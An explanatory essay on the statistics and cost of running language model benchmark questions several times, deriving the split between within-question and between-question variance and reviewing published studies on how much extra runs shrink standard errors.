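# Is Repeated Sampling Worth Its Cost in Language Model Benchmarks?

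## How a benchmark score is computed and where its random error comes from

A language model benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The questions may be multiple-choice items in chemistry, programming problems with hidden tests, or office tasks that take a model hundreds of steps using a file system and a command line. An evaluator gives the model every question, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the percentage of right answers as the model's score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and researchers use them to choose between models.

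Part of any benchmark score is luck, because a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A run is one independent attempt at one question, whether a single written answer or a long episode of work with tools. Evaluators can reduce this luck by running every question several times and averaging the results, but the number of runs varies widely. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, lists nine evaluations behind the company's main index. One has 3,000 knowledge questions that get one run each, and another has 40 hard science problems that get five runs each. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and 8 times on the hardest tier of the MATH competition problems.

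### Why two runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at zero the software always picks the most probable token, while above zero it can pick less probable ones. One unusual token early in a chain of reasoning can change the rest of the answer. Similarly, an agent that opens a different file in its third step may never open the one it would otherwise have read.

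Two runs at temperature zero often differ, even though they should be identical, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab with the fuller explanation. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the batch size changes with traffic, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Users can't control which batch their request joins. The change is usually harmless, but when the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely, it can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. The two answers then diverge from that token on.

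The effect on marks can be large. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that operate a scientific simulator, compared four runs of one GPT-5.1 setup. On 118 of the questions (59%), the model was right in some runs and wrong in others. Even a question that the model gets right nine times in ten has about a 34% chance of mixed results over four runs, so the model's chance of answering each of these 118 questions correctly need not be close to 50%.

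### From coin tosses to a variance

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe benchmarking as a two-stage process. First, each question receives a success probability p, the chance that the model, at the settings used, answers it correctly on one run. An easy question might have p = 0.98 and a very hard one p = 0.01. Then each run is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up correct with probability p. With N questions and K runs of each, the evaluator observes NK results but not p itself, and the score is the share of results that are correct.

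Extra runs change how far the score is likely to fall from its mean, but not the mean itself. The usual measure of this spread is the variance, the average squared distance between a quantity and its mean. Deriving the variance of a benchmark score takes four steps.

1. Take one run on one question. The mark is 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. With chance p the mark lies 1 - p above the mean, and with chance 1 - p it lies p below. The variance is p(1-p)² + (1-p)p², which simplifies to p(1-p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero for a question that the model always or never gets right.
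2. Average K runs on that question. Variances of independent results add, and dividing a sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average has variance p(1-p)/K.
3. Average over the N questions. Write W, the within-question variance, for the mean of p(1-p) over questions. By the same reasoning the score has variance W/(NK), provided the questions stay the same.
4. Let the questions vary too. The benchmark's writers might have picked N other questions of the same kind, some easier and some harder. Write B, the between-question variance, for the variance of p across questions. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of one question's average into the variance of its expected value, which is B, and the mean variance around that expected value, which is W/K. Averaging over N independent questions divides the sum by N.

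The result is:

**variance of the score = (B + W/K)/N**

Miller (2024) reaches the same split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Zhang and colleagues prove it as a lemma. The formula also applies outside tests of knowledge and skill. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it for a safety test with 200 prompts and 8 responses per prompt.

When K is 1, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the random error repeated runs would remove. If m is the mean success probability, B is the mean of p² minus m², and W is m minus the mean of p², so B + W = m(1-m) regardless of how p varies across questions. Suppose a model is certain to solve half the questions in one benchmark and certain to fail the rest, while in a second benchmark it has a 50% chance on every question. Both benchmarks have an expected score of 50% and a single-run variance of 0.25/N, but repeating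 runs removes none of the error on the first and can remove all of it on the second.

### Two targets for one score

The variances from steps 3 and 4 are both correct, but they apply to different targets. The fixed-set target is the model's expected score on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and the benchmark score estimates it with variance W/(NK). The population target is the model's expected score on the wider range of questions from which the benchmark is drawn, or is at least regarded by the evaluator as drawn, and the benchmark score estimates it with variance (B + W/K)/N. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction, using the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

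Under the fixed-set target, differences in question difficulty are a property of the benchmark rather than a source of random error, so the evaluator can bring the error as close to zero as desired by adding runs. Under the population target, the B/N term remains no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

An engineer who reruns a company's test suite to see whether a software update changed the results needs the fixed-set target, as does anyone trying to reproduce a published score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two more cases for the fixed-set target, a driving theory test with public questions and a list of specific open problems that people want solved. A hospital choosing a model for queries that patients have not yet written needs the population target, as does a developer who advertises a model as better at mathematics.

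Wang thinks the second kind of case covers most evaluations, because people care about the ability behind the score, and treats the fixed set as the wrong target with a few exceptions. NIST lets evaluators choose and asks only that they state their choice clearly. NIST's position seems right for a benchmark whose questions are not a sample of anything definable. Miller himself calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". But an evaluator who chooses the fixed set has no basis for claims about new questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

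A common shortcut gives the wrong variance for both targets. It treats each mark as a separate question, so 100 questions with five runs each count as 500 questions, and the variance comes out as (B + W)/(NK). This is too small for the population target, because it divides B by K even though repeated runs do not reduce B. It is too large for the fixed-set target, because B should not be included at all. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about repeated-run testing of programming problems.

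### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated score and its target. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Given a reasonably large number of questions, intervals built this way contain the target about 95% of the time. Wang does this calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that scores 50% on one run per question, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/164, or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the population target is roughly 42% to 58%.

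When each question is run several times, Miller computes the standard error for the population target by averaging each question's runs, taking the standard deviation of the N averages, and dividing by the square root of N. The variance of those averages already includes both B and W/K, so the evaluator need not separate them. The fixed-set target does require an estimate of W, which has to come from differences between runs of the same question and so requires at least two runs.

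When W is the only source of error, the standard error is the square root of W/(NK), so halving it takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Under the population target, the same increases in runs reduce the standard error by less, because they do not reduce B.

A figure from Epoch AI gives a feel for the sizes. For the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, Epoch AI obtained a mean of 0.55 on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, plus or minus a standard error of 0.03. W can never exceed 0.25, so over 198 questions and 16 runs the error from rerunning alone is at most 0.9 points. The 3 points must therefore include B, which makes this a statement about the population target. One run per question would have given a standard error of about 3.5 points. Sixteen times the work bought perhaps half a point. (A band of one standard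 error either side, which is what Epoch AI plots, holds the target only about 68% of the time.)

Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the ten-point gap to different evaluation settings, but it could not say which ones because publishers often leave out the prompt and temperature they used. More runs would not have closed the gap, because they only reduce random error around the expected score at one set of settings, and different settings can have different expected scores.

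The formulas also assume that runs of the same question are independent of each other and that the questions are drawn independently. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider would break the first assumption if it stored and reused answers or changed its service partway through. Many questions don't meet the second. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Rerunning DROP would not reduce the error that comes from having so few passages.

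### Miller's worked example

How much repetition helps under the population target depends on W relative to B. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so very easy, middling and very hard questions are equally common. The mean of p is 1/2 and the mean of p² is 1/3, so B = 1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12 and W = 1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6. Within-question variance is twice the between-question variance, which favours repeating runs.

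For these values, the variance with K runs is the single-run variance times (1 + 2/K)/3. The table shows the share of variance that repetition removes and, for a benchmark of 100 such questions, the standard error under each target.

| Runs per question (K) | Variance removed, population target | Standard error, population target | Standard error, fixed-set target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
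| 2 | 1/3 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 5/9 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 24 | 23/36 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| unlimited | 2/3 | 2.9 points | 0 |

The second run of each question removes a third of the single-run variance. The third and fourth runs together remove another sixth, and the fifth and sixth another eighteenth. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, so repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + W/B, the variance ceiling, which is 3 here. An evaluator could reach the precision of unlimited runs by running 300 questions once each, if another 200 questions of the same kind were available at a reasonable price.

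By Miller's rule, K is large enough once W/K is far below B, because B then makes up nearly all the variance. In this example, that requires a K well above 2. How far below is a matter of judgement. At K = 6, W/K is still a third of B, but even unlimited further runs would only lower the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.9.

An evaluator can sometimes eliminate W without repeated runs. If a multiple-choice test requires the model to answer in its first token, the probability the model assigns to the correct token is p. The evaluator can record p instead of the 1 or 0 from a single run, which removes as much random error as averaging unlimited runs would. This method requires a provider that discloses token probabilities, and it doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, because p then depends on every chain of reasoning the model might have written.

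Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random error, unless temperature zero is what the evaluator wants to study. Suppose the questions are true-or-false, with p spread evenly as before. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below one half becomes 0. W falls to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the variance is the same as for a single run at the old temperature, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The expected score can also change. If p had ranged evenly from 1/3 to 1, its mean would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and the evaluator would be measuring a different quantity.

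### What another run costs

Providers charge by the token, and for models that reason at length, most of the tokens are output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for that model, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 wrote 143.7 million output tokens at its highest effort setting and 13.1 million at its lowest (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At $50 per million, that is about $7,200 and $655 before input charges. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the whole bill for the index by the number of tasks to get an average cost per task, which was $3.76 at the highest setting.

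Tool use and grading add to the cost. In one Artificial Analysis evaluation, an agent may take up to 500 turns on a single task inside a rented virtual machine. In another, models answer 100 questions about long documents totaling 4,592 pages, and a grading model checks the answers against 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis runs every question five times, so each model it tests must read 22,960 pages, and the grading model must make 6,375 judgments.

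Almost all of this cost recurs with each run, so the total grows in proportion to K. Stored input is a partial exception because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that its servers have recently processed, so the prompt may cost less on a second run. Output gets no such discount.

If each run of a question costs $3.76, running the table's 100 questions once costs $376. A second run of each costs another $376 and reduces the standard error for the population target from 5.0 points to 4.1. Going from 6 runs per question to 24 costs $6,768 more and reduces it from 3.3 to 3.0. For the fixed-set target, the same $6,768 would halve the standard error.

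Evaluators usually choose a number of runs in advance and use it for every question. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, objects that they keep testing after the estimates are already precise. In a trial design with 200 questions and ten runs of each, Pilditch's stopping rule, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. Zhang and colleagues argue for multiple runs but leave the smallest sufficient number to future research. The formula gives no universal number either, because W and B differ between benchmarks and between models on the same benchmark, and a comparison of two models has its own W and B.

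## Fifty answers per question on four benchmarks

Miller's example assumes success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real benchmarks have other values of W and B, and Zhang and colleagues report enough detail to estimate both. They collected 50 answers to every question on four benchmarks from four open models released in 2024. They first posted the study in February 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

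The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B (B stands for bill billions of parameters). MMLU-Pro has 12,187 questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems. IFEval has 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, and MuSR has 756 questions that take several steps of reasoning about a story. The researchers sampled the 50 answers at temperature 0.7, then produced one more answer per question by greedy decoding (temperature zero). The sampled answers alone total 740,150 per model, against 14,803 for a single pass through all four benchmarks.

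Each cell below gives the greedy score and then the average over 50 sampled runs, in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.2 (0.45); 46.1 (0.39) | 63.8 (0.44); 63.4 (0.40) | 53.3 (0.45); 53.0 (0.36) | 39.7 (0.44); 36.3 (0.29) |
| GSM8K | 86.1 (0.95); 85.6 (0.68) | 95.6 (0.56); 95.3 (0.45) | 90.2 (0.82); 90.2 (0.65) | 86.1 (0.95); 84.9 (0.73) |
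| IFEval | 74.5 (1.87); 71.1 (1.51) | 82.6 (1.64); 80.2 (1.42) | 72.6 (1.92); 71.2 (1.64) | 51.4 (2.15); 49.8 (1.65) |
| MuSR | 24.8 (1.65); 29.0 (1.00) | 56.3 (1.80); 57.9 (1.40) | 49.2 (1.82); 50.9 (0.98) | 49.7 (1.82); 50.8 (0.91) |

### Where the gain flattens

These standard errors are for the population target, so they include both B and W/K. Llama 8B's average score on MuSR is 29.0%, so B + W = 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206, and a single sampled run has a standard error of √(0.206/756), or 1.65 points. With 50 runs the standard error is 1.00 points, so B + W/50 = 756 × 0.01² = 0.0756. Subtracting the two equations gives W of about 0.133 and B of about 0.073. The same steps for Llama 70B on GSM8K give W of about 0.018 and B of about 0.026. These values are rough because the published errors have only two decimals, but they are accurate enough to estimate the standard errors for numbers of runs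 that the study did not report.

| Runs per question (K) | MuSR, Llama 8B: population target | MuSR, Llama 8B: fixed-set target | GSM8K, Llama 70B: population target | GSM8K, Llama 70B: fixed-set target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

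MuSR is a favourable case for repetition, with a variance ceiling of 2.8, but under the population target the first four extra runs reduce the error by half a point and the next 45 by only 0.15. On GSM8K, where the ceiling is 1.7, all 49 extra runs together reduce the error by 0.13 points. An evaluator who stopped at five runs would get most of the benefit on both benchmarks with a tenth of the answers. One run on each of about 2,060 questions similar to MuSR's would match its 50-run error with 2,060 answers instead of 37,800, but someone would first have to write 1,300 new questions.

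Under the fixed-set target, going from five runs to 50 still divides the error by more than three. Zhang and colleagues use the same target in their IFEval demonstration. They drew 1, 5, 10 or 20 of their 50 answers per question, repeated each draw 1,000 times, and found that the intervals narrowed around the 50-run score as the number of answers grew. Every draw used the same 541 questions, so the demonstration could not show the error that comes from B.

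In the researchers' similar example of a wrong ranking, Ministral 8B consistently beat Llama 8B on GPQA when they averaged many runs, but Llama had a 20% chance of coming out ahead when each model was run once. If run scores follow a normal curve, the true gap is about 0.84 standard deviations of the single-run difference. Averaging five runs of each model would then cut the chance of a wrong order on those questions to about 3%, and ten runs would cut it below 0.5%.

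### Gaps that answer-level randomness cannot explain

The study also reports the gap between the best and worst single run for each model and benchmark. This gap is a check on the coin-toss picture, which predicts its size. All the runs use the same questions, so B does not affect the gap, and the standard deviation of a run's score is √(W/N). The best and worst of 50 independent draws from a normal curve differ by about 4.5 standard deviations on average. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gap that Zhang and colleagues report, in points, and the second is the gap that the formula predicts from their standard errors.

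| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10.0; 1.0 | 3.9; 0.8 | 1.3; 1.2 | 1.5; 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 18.6; 3.1 | 4.8; 1.7 | 2.3; 2.3 | 3.1; 3.0 |
| IFEval | 8.3; 5.6 | 5.9; 4.4 | 5.9; 4.8 | 5.6; 6.3 |
| MuSR | 8.2; 6.0 | 5.4; 5.1 | 8.3; 7.0 | 8.6; 7.2 |

The prediction is close for Qwen and Ministral on the two large benchmarks and tolerable on the two small ones. For both Llama models, it is far off on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. A gap of 18.6 points on GSM8K is about 27 standard deviations of a single run. Even between the best and worst of 1,000 runs, the expected gap would be only 4.5 points.

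Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. They attribute the large gaps to the instability of single runs, "particularly for small datasets", and cite their variance formula in support. But the worst mismatches are on the two largest benchmarks, where the formula predicts the smallest gaps.

Something probably went wrong with whole runs. A server fault, a wrong prompt template, a length limit that cut answers short, or a failure to extract the final answers could each lower a run's score on many questions at once. The published numbers don't show which of these happened. A single bad run in 50 would be enough to produce the gap.

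If whole runs can shift, the variance of the score becomes (B + W/K)/N + R/K, where R is the variance of these shifts. Adding questions does not reduce the R/K term, but repeating the runs does, provided that the evaluator launches them separately and the same fault doesn't affect them all. Standard errors computed from the spread between questions leave out this term, since a shift that affects all questions alike barely changes that spread.

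Even where W is small, a second run is worthwhile because it can expose a faulty one. Two normal runs of Llama 8B on GSM8K should differ by about one point, so a run that came out 15 points low would be obvious. The evaluator could then find the fault and discard the run. Averaging it in instead would leave an error of 7.5 points with two runs and 0.3 points with 50.

### Is temperature zero a cheap substitute?

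Greedy decoding takes one pass, and a second pass would return the same answers, apart from the rounding effects of batching. That suits an engineer checking a software update. It is less suitable for estimating how a model performs at the temperature its users choose, because the expected score can differ at that temperature.

The clearest example is Ministral on MMLU-Pro, where its greedy score was 39.7% and its sampled average was 36.3%. A single sampled run on 12,187 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so chance does not explain the 3.4-point gap. The direction of the gap also depends on the benchmark. The greedy score equalled or exceeded the sampled average in all 12 comparisons on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and IFEval, but was lower in all four on MuSR, by as much as 4.2 points for Llama 8B.

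Greedy decoding doesn't reduce the error under the population target either. Zhang and colleagues found increases in variance similar to the one in Miller's true-or-false example, where temperature zero triples the minimum variance. For Qwen on MuSR, the standard error was 1.82 points with greedy decoding and 0.98 with 50 sampled runs, which makes the variance 3.4 times as high with greedy decoding. The ratio was 4 for Ministral and about 1.5 for Llama 70B on GSM8K, where the probability of a correct answer is already near 0 or 1 for most questions.

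Repeated greedy runs sometimes differ by more than rounding would suggest. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* describes a 2025 preprint by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models ten times on eight tasks at settings that should have been deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores were about as spread out at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more so. This is limited evidence about single answers, because a strategy may make many model calls and some random choices of its own. The paper lists such choices, along with batching, as possible causes of the spread. Providers of newer reasoning models often don't let users set the temperature.

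### Question difficulty and faulty questions

Fifty answers per question give an estimate of p for each question, which a single run cannot do. On GSM8K, most of the estimates are near 0 or 1. On the other three benchmarks, many lie in between, though fewer for Llama 70B than for the smaller models. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 on GSM8K and MuSR, Llama 8B's estimates moved further towards the middle, while Llama 70B's changed less. W therefore depends on temperature as well as on the model and benchmark.

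A very low p can mean that a question is hard or that its answer key is wrong. To tell these apart, the researchers grouped the 50 answers to each question by final result, multiplied each group's share of the answers by the logarithm of that share, and summed the products. The sum is 0 if all the answers agree and falls further below 0 as they vary more. If a model keeps giving the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may well be wrong.

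The researchers selected the GSM8K questions that Llama 70B answered correctly at most 10% of the time and with an agreement score of at least -0.8. (With natural logarithms, an even split between two answers scores -0.69, which meets this threshold.) They judged eight of the 18 selected questions (44.4%) to be mislabelled or ambiguous. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the answer key gives their total over 30 days as 150 instead of 240. In another, it is unclear whether the number of seats a host needs for an event includes her own.

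This is useful, but it's hardly worth 50 runs of the whole benchmark. The paper estimates that about 5% of GSM8K questions, or some 66, are faulty, so the search found perhaps an eighth of them. Llama 70B misses about 62 GSM8K questions per run, and a question with p below 0.1 has at least a 90% chance of being among them. After one full run, repeating only the missed questions 49 times would take about 3,000 more answers instead of 65,000 and would find nearly all of the same suspect questions.

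### Thirty runs, three runs and a hundred

Zhang and colleagues don't justify their choice of 50 answers per question, but Potamitis and colleagues calculated how many runs they needed for ReasonBENCH. It uses 30 runs of each setup on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing, with 50 to 109 questions per task. One part compares 12 models under plain prompting. The other uses only GPT-4.1 Nano and compares ten reasoning strategies, such as taking a vote among several answers or searching through a tree of partial solutions.

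Their power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs to detect an effect, had two stages. They first calculated that the standard deviation of whole-run scores must be at most about 2.1 points for a test to detect a five-point difference between two systems with 90% probability. They then calculated that, if the true standard deviation were 4 points, it would take nine runs to show that it exceeded this limit.

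Nine runs are enough to show that there is a problem, but a reliable comparison can take more. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a five-point difference with 90% probability when scores have a standard deviation of 4 points takes about 15 runs of each system. Scores vary this much largely because the question sets are small. With W = 0.16, the standard deviation is 4 points for a run on 100 questions and about 1.5 points for a run on 756 questions, the size of MuSR.

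For the 12 models, the median width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 5 points with three runs to 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30. Potatmitis and colleagues obtained these intervals by resampling runs, so they apply to the fixed-set target. If B were 0.1 on a 100-question task, the interval for the population target would stay more than 12 points wide however many runs they added. Thirty runs are better suited to their aim of describing how much a system varies on a given task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%.

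ReasonBENCH also gives some evidence on whether whole runs often shift, as they seem to have done for the Llama models. Differences between entire repeats accounted for 0.6% of the variance of individual marks in the model comparison and 1.2% in the strategy comparison. With about 85 questions per task, randomness in individual answers would alone produce roughly 0.3%. Whole-run shifts were therefore probably small on average, though an average over so many setups could hide a rare failed run.

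*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems only three times each at temperature 0.7, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers marked all the answers by hand, so each extra run of the full design added 3,360 answers to check.

The reported average standard error was 2.88 points with one run, 2.85 with two and 2.73 with three, a reduction of only 5% from one run to three. The formulas predict a larger reduction from three runs, about 11% under the population target, given the average intraclass correlation of 0.68, and 42% under the fixed-set target. Three runs give a poor estimate of run-to-run spread, so the 5% figure deserves little weight.

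The intraclass correlations are more informative, because the variance ceiling is 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, giving ceilings from about 2.1 down to 1.2. Models in the GPT-4 family changed their answers on about 35% of problems, compared with 10% for Grok-4, then one of the newest models in the test. In most settings, Grok-4 and o3-mini had correlations of at least 0.77. At that level, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error for the population target by at most 12%. If newer models keep getting more consistent, repeated runs will reduce this error less.

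Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues base their case for repetition on rankings instead. In 10 of 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. They find that two runs remove about 83% of these reversals and recommend two as the default. But the three-run ranking is itself a noisy estimate, and it isn't independent of the rankings they compare with it. A ranking from two of the runs uses two-thirds of the same data, and a ranking from all three agrees with it by definition. They also counted a ranking as changed if only one of its 28 pairs swapped. No difference between models gained or lost statistical significance between one run and three, which suggests that the swaps were mostly between models too close to tell apart with 105 problems.

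*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data science prompts about 100 times to map the full range of a model's behaviour, including how often the model completes the task and whether its code runs. This takes more runs than estimating an average. A failure that occurs 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of appearing in five runs and about an 87% chance in 100.

### The price of a run also varies

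Models that reason before answering produce thinking tokens, text that the user may never see but pays for at the output rate. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, a Stanford-led study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of these tokens varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. They ran 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, six times on each of three models. On average, the most expensive run of a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the cheapest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation for a single problem averaged 29% of its mean. GPT-5 Mini varied most, at 38%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 24% and Gemini 3 Flash at 13%.

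An evaluator budgeting for a benchmark can mostly ignore this variation because it averages out across problems. If the 60 problems cost about the same and vary independently, a 29% spread in the cost of each becomes a spread of less than 4% in the total. Similarly, in ReasonBENCH, the cost of a typical run differed from the mean by 0.8% to 10%, depending on the reasoning strategy.

Relying on listed prices is a bigger budgeting mistake. In 21.8% of Chen and colleagues' pairwise comparisons of models, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a later count of roughly one in three, from 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions it cost $219.50 per run, enough to pay for six runs of GPT-5.2 at $35.10 each.

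At these prices, going from five runs per question to 50 would cost another $1,580 for GPT-5.2 and $9,880 for Gemini 3 Flash. If W and B were the same as for Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro, the standard error for the population target would fall from 0.82 points to 0.81.

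## Repeating runs or adding questions: 16 models on 99 programming problems

An evaluator with money for more runs can repeat the same questions or add new ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeating questions can achieve on one benchmark, in a study posted at the end of May 2026 and revised in October. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems in the style of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model wrote a Python solution to each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 runs, each marked as a pass or a fail. The temperature was 0.3 for every model except o4-mini, which ran without a temperature setting.

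The researchers left two models out of their summary figures because those models' output limits differed between the two halves of the benchmark. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the other 14 models under the detailed prompt.

### How much repetition can achieve

The variance ceiling, 1 + W/B, is the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score under the population target. Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71. The median was 1.29 under the minimal prompt.

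The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model, with a range of 2% to 23% across models.

At a ceiling of 1.34, one run on each of 133 problems would be as precise as unlimited runs on the original 99. Zhou and colleagues used 495 runs per model and prompt, which narrowed the median model's interval by about 11% compared with a single pass of 99 runs.

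The table shows four of the models. The standard errors, in percentage points, follow from the published values of W and B.

| Model | W | B | Variance ceiling | Population target: 1 run, 5 runs, unlimited | Fixed-set target: 1 run, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.011 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 4.8, 4.7, 4.7 | 1.1, 0.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.057 | 0.177 | 1.32 | 4.9, 4.4, 4.2 | 2.4, 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.163 | 1.53 | 5.0, 4.3, 4.1 | 3.0, 1.3 |
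| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.064 | 0.090 | 1.71 | 3.9, 3.2, 3.0 | 2.5, 1.1 |

The ceilings are low because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, ranging from 65% to 95% across models. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the ceiling is 3, only a third of questions would give five matching results.

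A model can have a high ceiling without being erratic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest W of the 14 models, but Gemini 3 Flash had a higher ceiling because its B was much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash passed 81% of its runs, so most of its success probabilities were close to 1 and differed little. The three best-scoring models all had ceilings above 1.5, although two of them had below-median W.

### The ceiling on other benchmarks

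These measurements come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and W tends to rise with temperature. They also depend on which problems were in the set. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated the ceilings on random subsets of 50 problems, the median across models mostly stayed between 1.25 and 1.44, but Gemini 3 Flash's ceiling ranged from 1.44 to 2.24. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out stored answers, which would make a model look perfectly consistent, but only Qwen-Turbo came close to that pattern.

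Some agent benchmarks have an even lower ceiling. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, reports five runs of 50 tasks by the model Astra. Astra got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six. These counts give a ceiling of about 1.08.

Agents that search the web can be much less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning tasks, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. They report intraclass correlations, B/(B+W), of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest correlations put the ceiling at 3.3 on GAIA and 2.0 on FRAMES.

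The figure of 3.3 is for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, which has only 26 questions. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of them correctly on average, so a few questions determine the result. GPT-5's ceiling on the same questions was 1.6. The researchers also counted any run longer than two minutes as wrong, so slow servers may have increased W.

### Treating every run as a separate question

A pooled interval is calculated as if 99 problems with five runs each were 495 separate problems. Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, this interval was about half as wide as it should be for the population target and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed-set target.

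Both errors follow from the intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B+W). For the population target, dividing the correct variance by the pooled variance, (B + W)/(NK), gives

**(KB + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (K - 1)ρ**

With K = 5 and the median ρ of 0.74, the ratio is 3.96 and its square root is 2.0. For the fixed-set target, the correct variance is W/(NK), so the pooled variance is too large by a factor of (B + W)/W = 1/(1 - ρ). This factor is 3.8, and its square root is also about 2.

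The two errors are the same size by coincidence, because the first grows with the number of runs per question and the second does not depend on it. At 50 runs per question, the pooled interval would be about six times too narrow.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of results for each of three models to see how often each kind of interval contained its target. The pooled intervals should have contained the population target 95% of the time, but did so 67% of the time for Qwen-Plus, 72% for Gemini 3 Flash and 60% for Qwen-Turbo. The researchers' preferred method came within a percentage point of 95% for all three. It draws 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing repeats, then draws five runs from each selected problem in the same way and calculates a score. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

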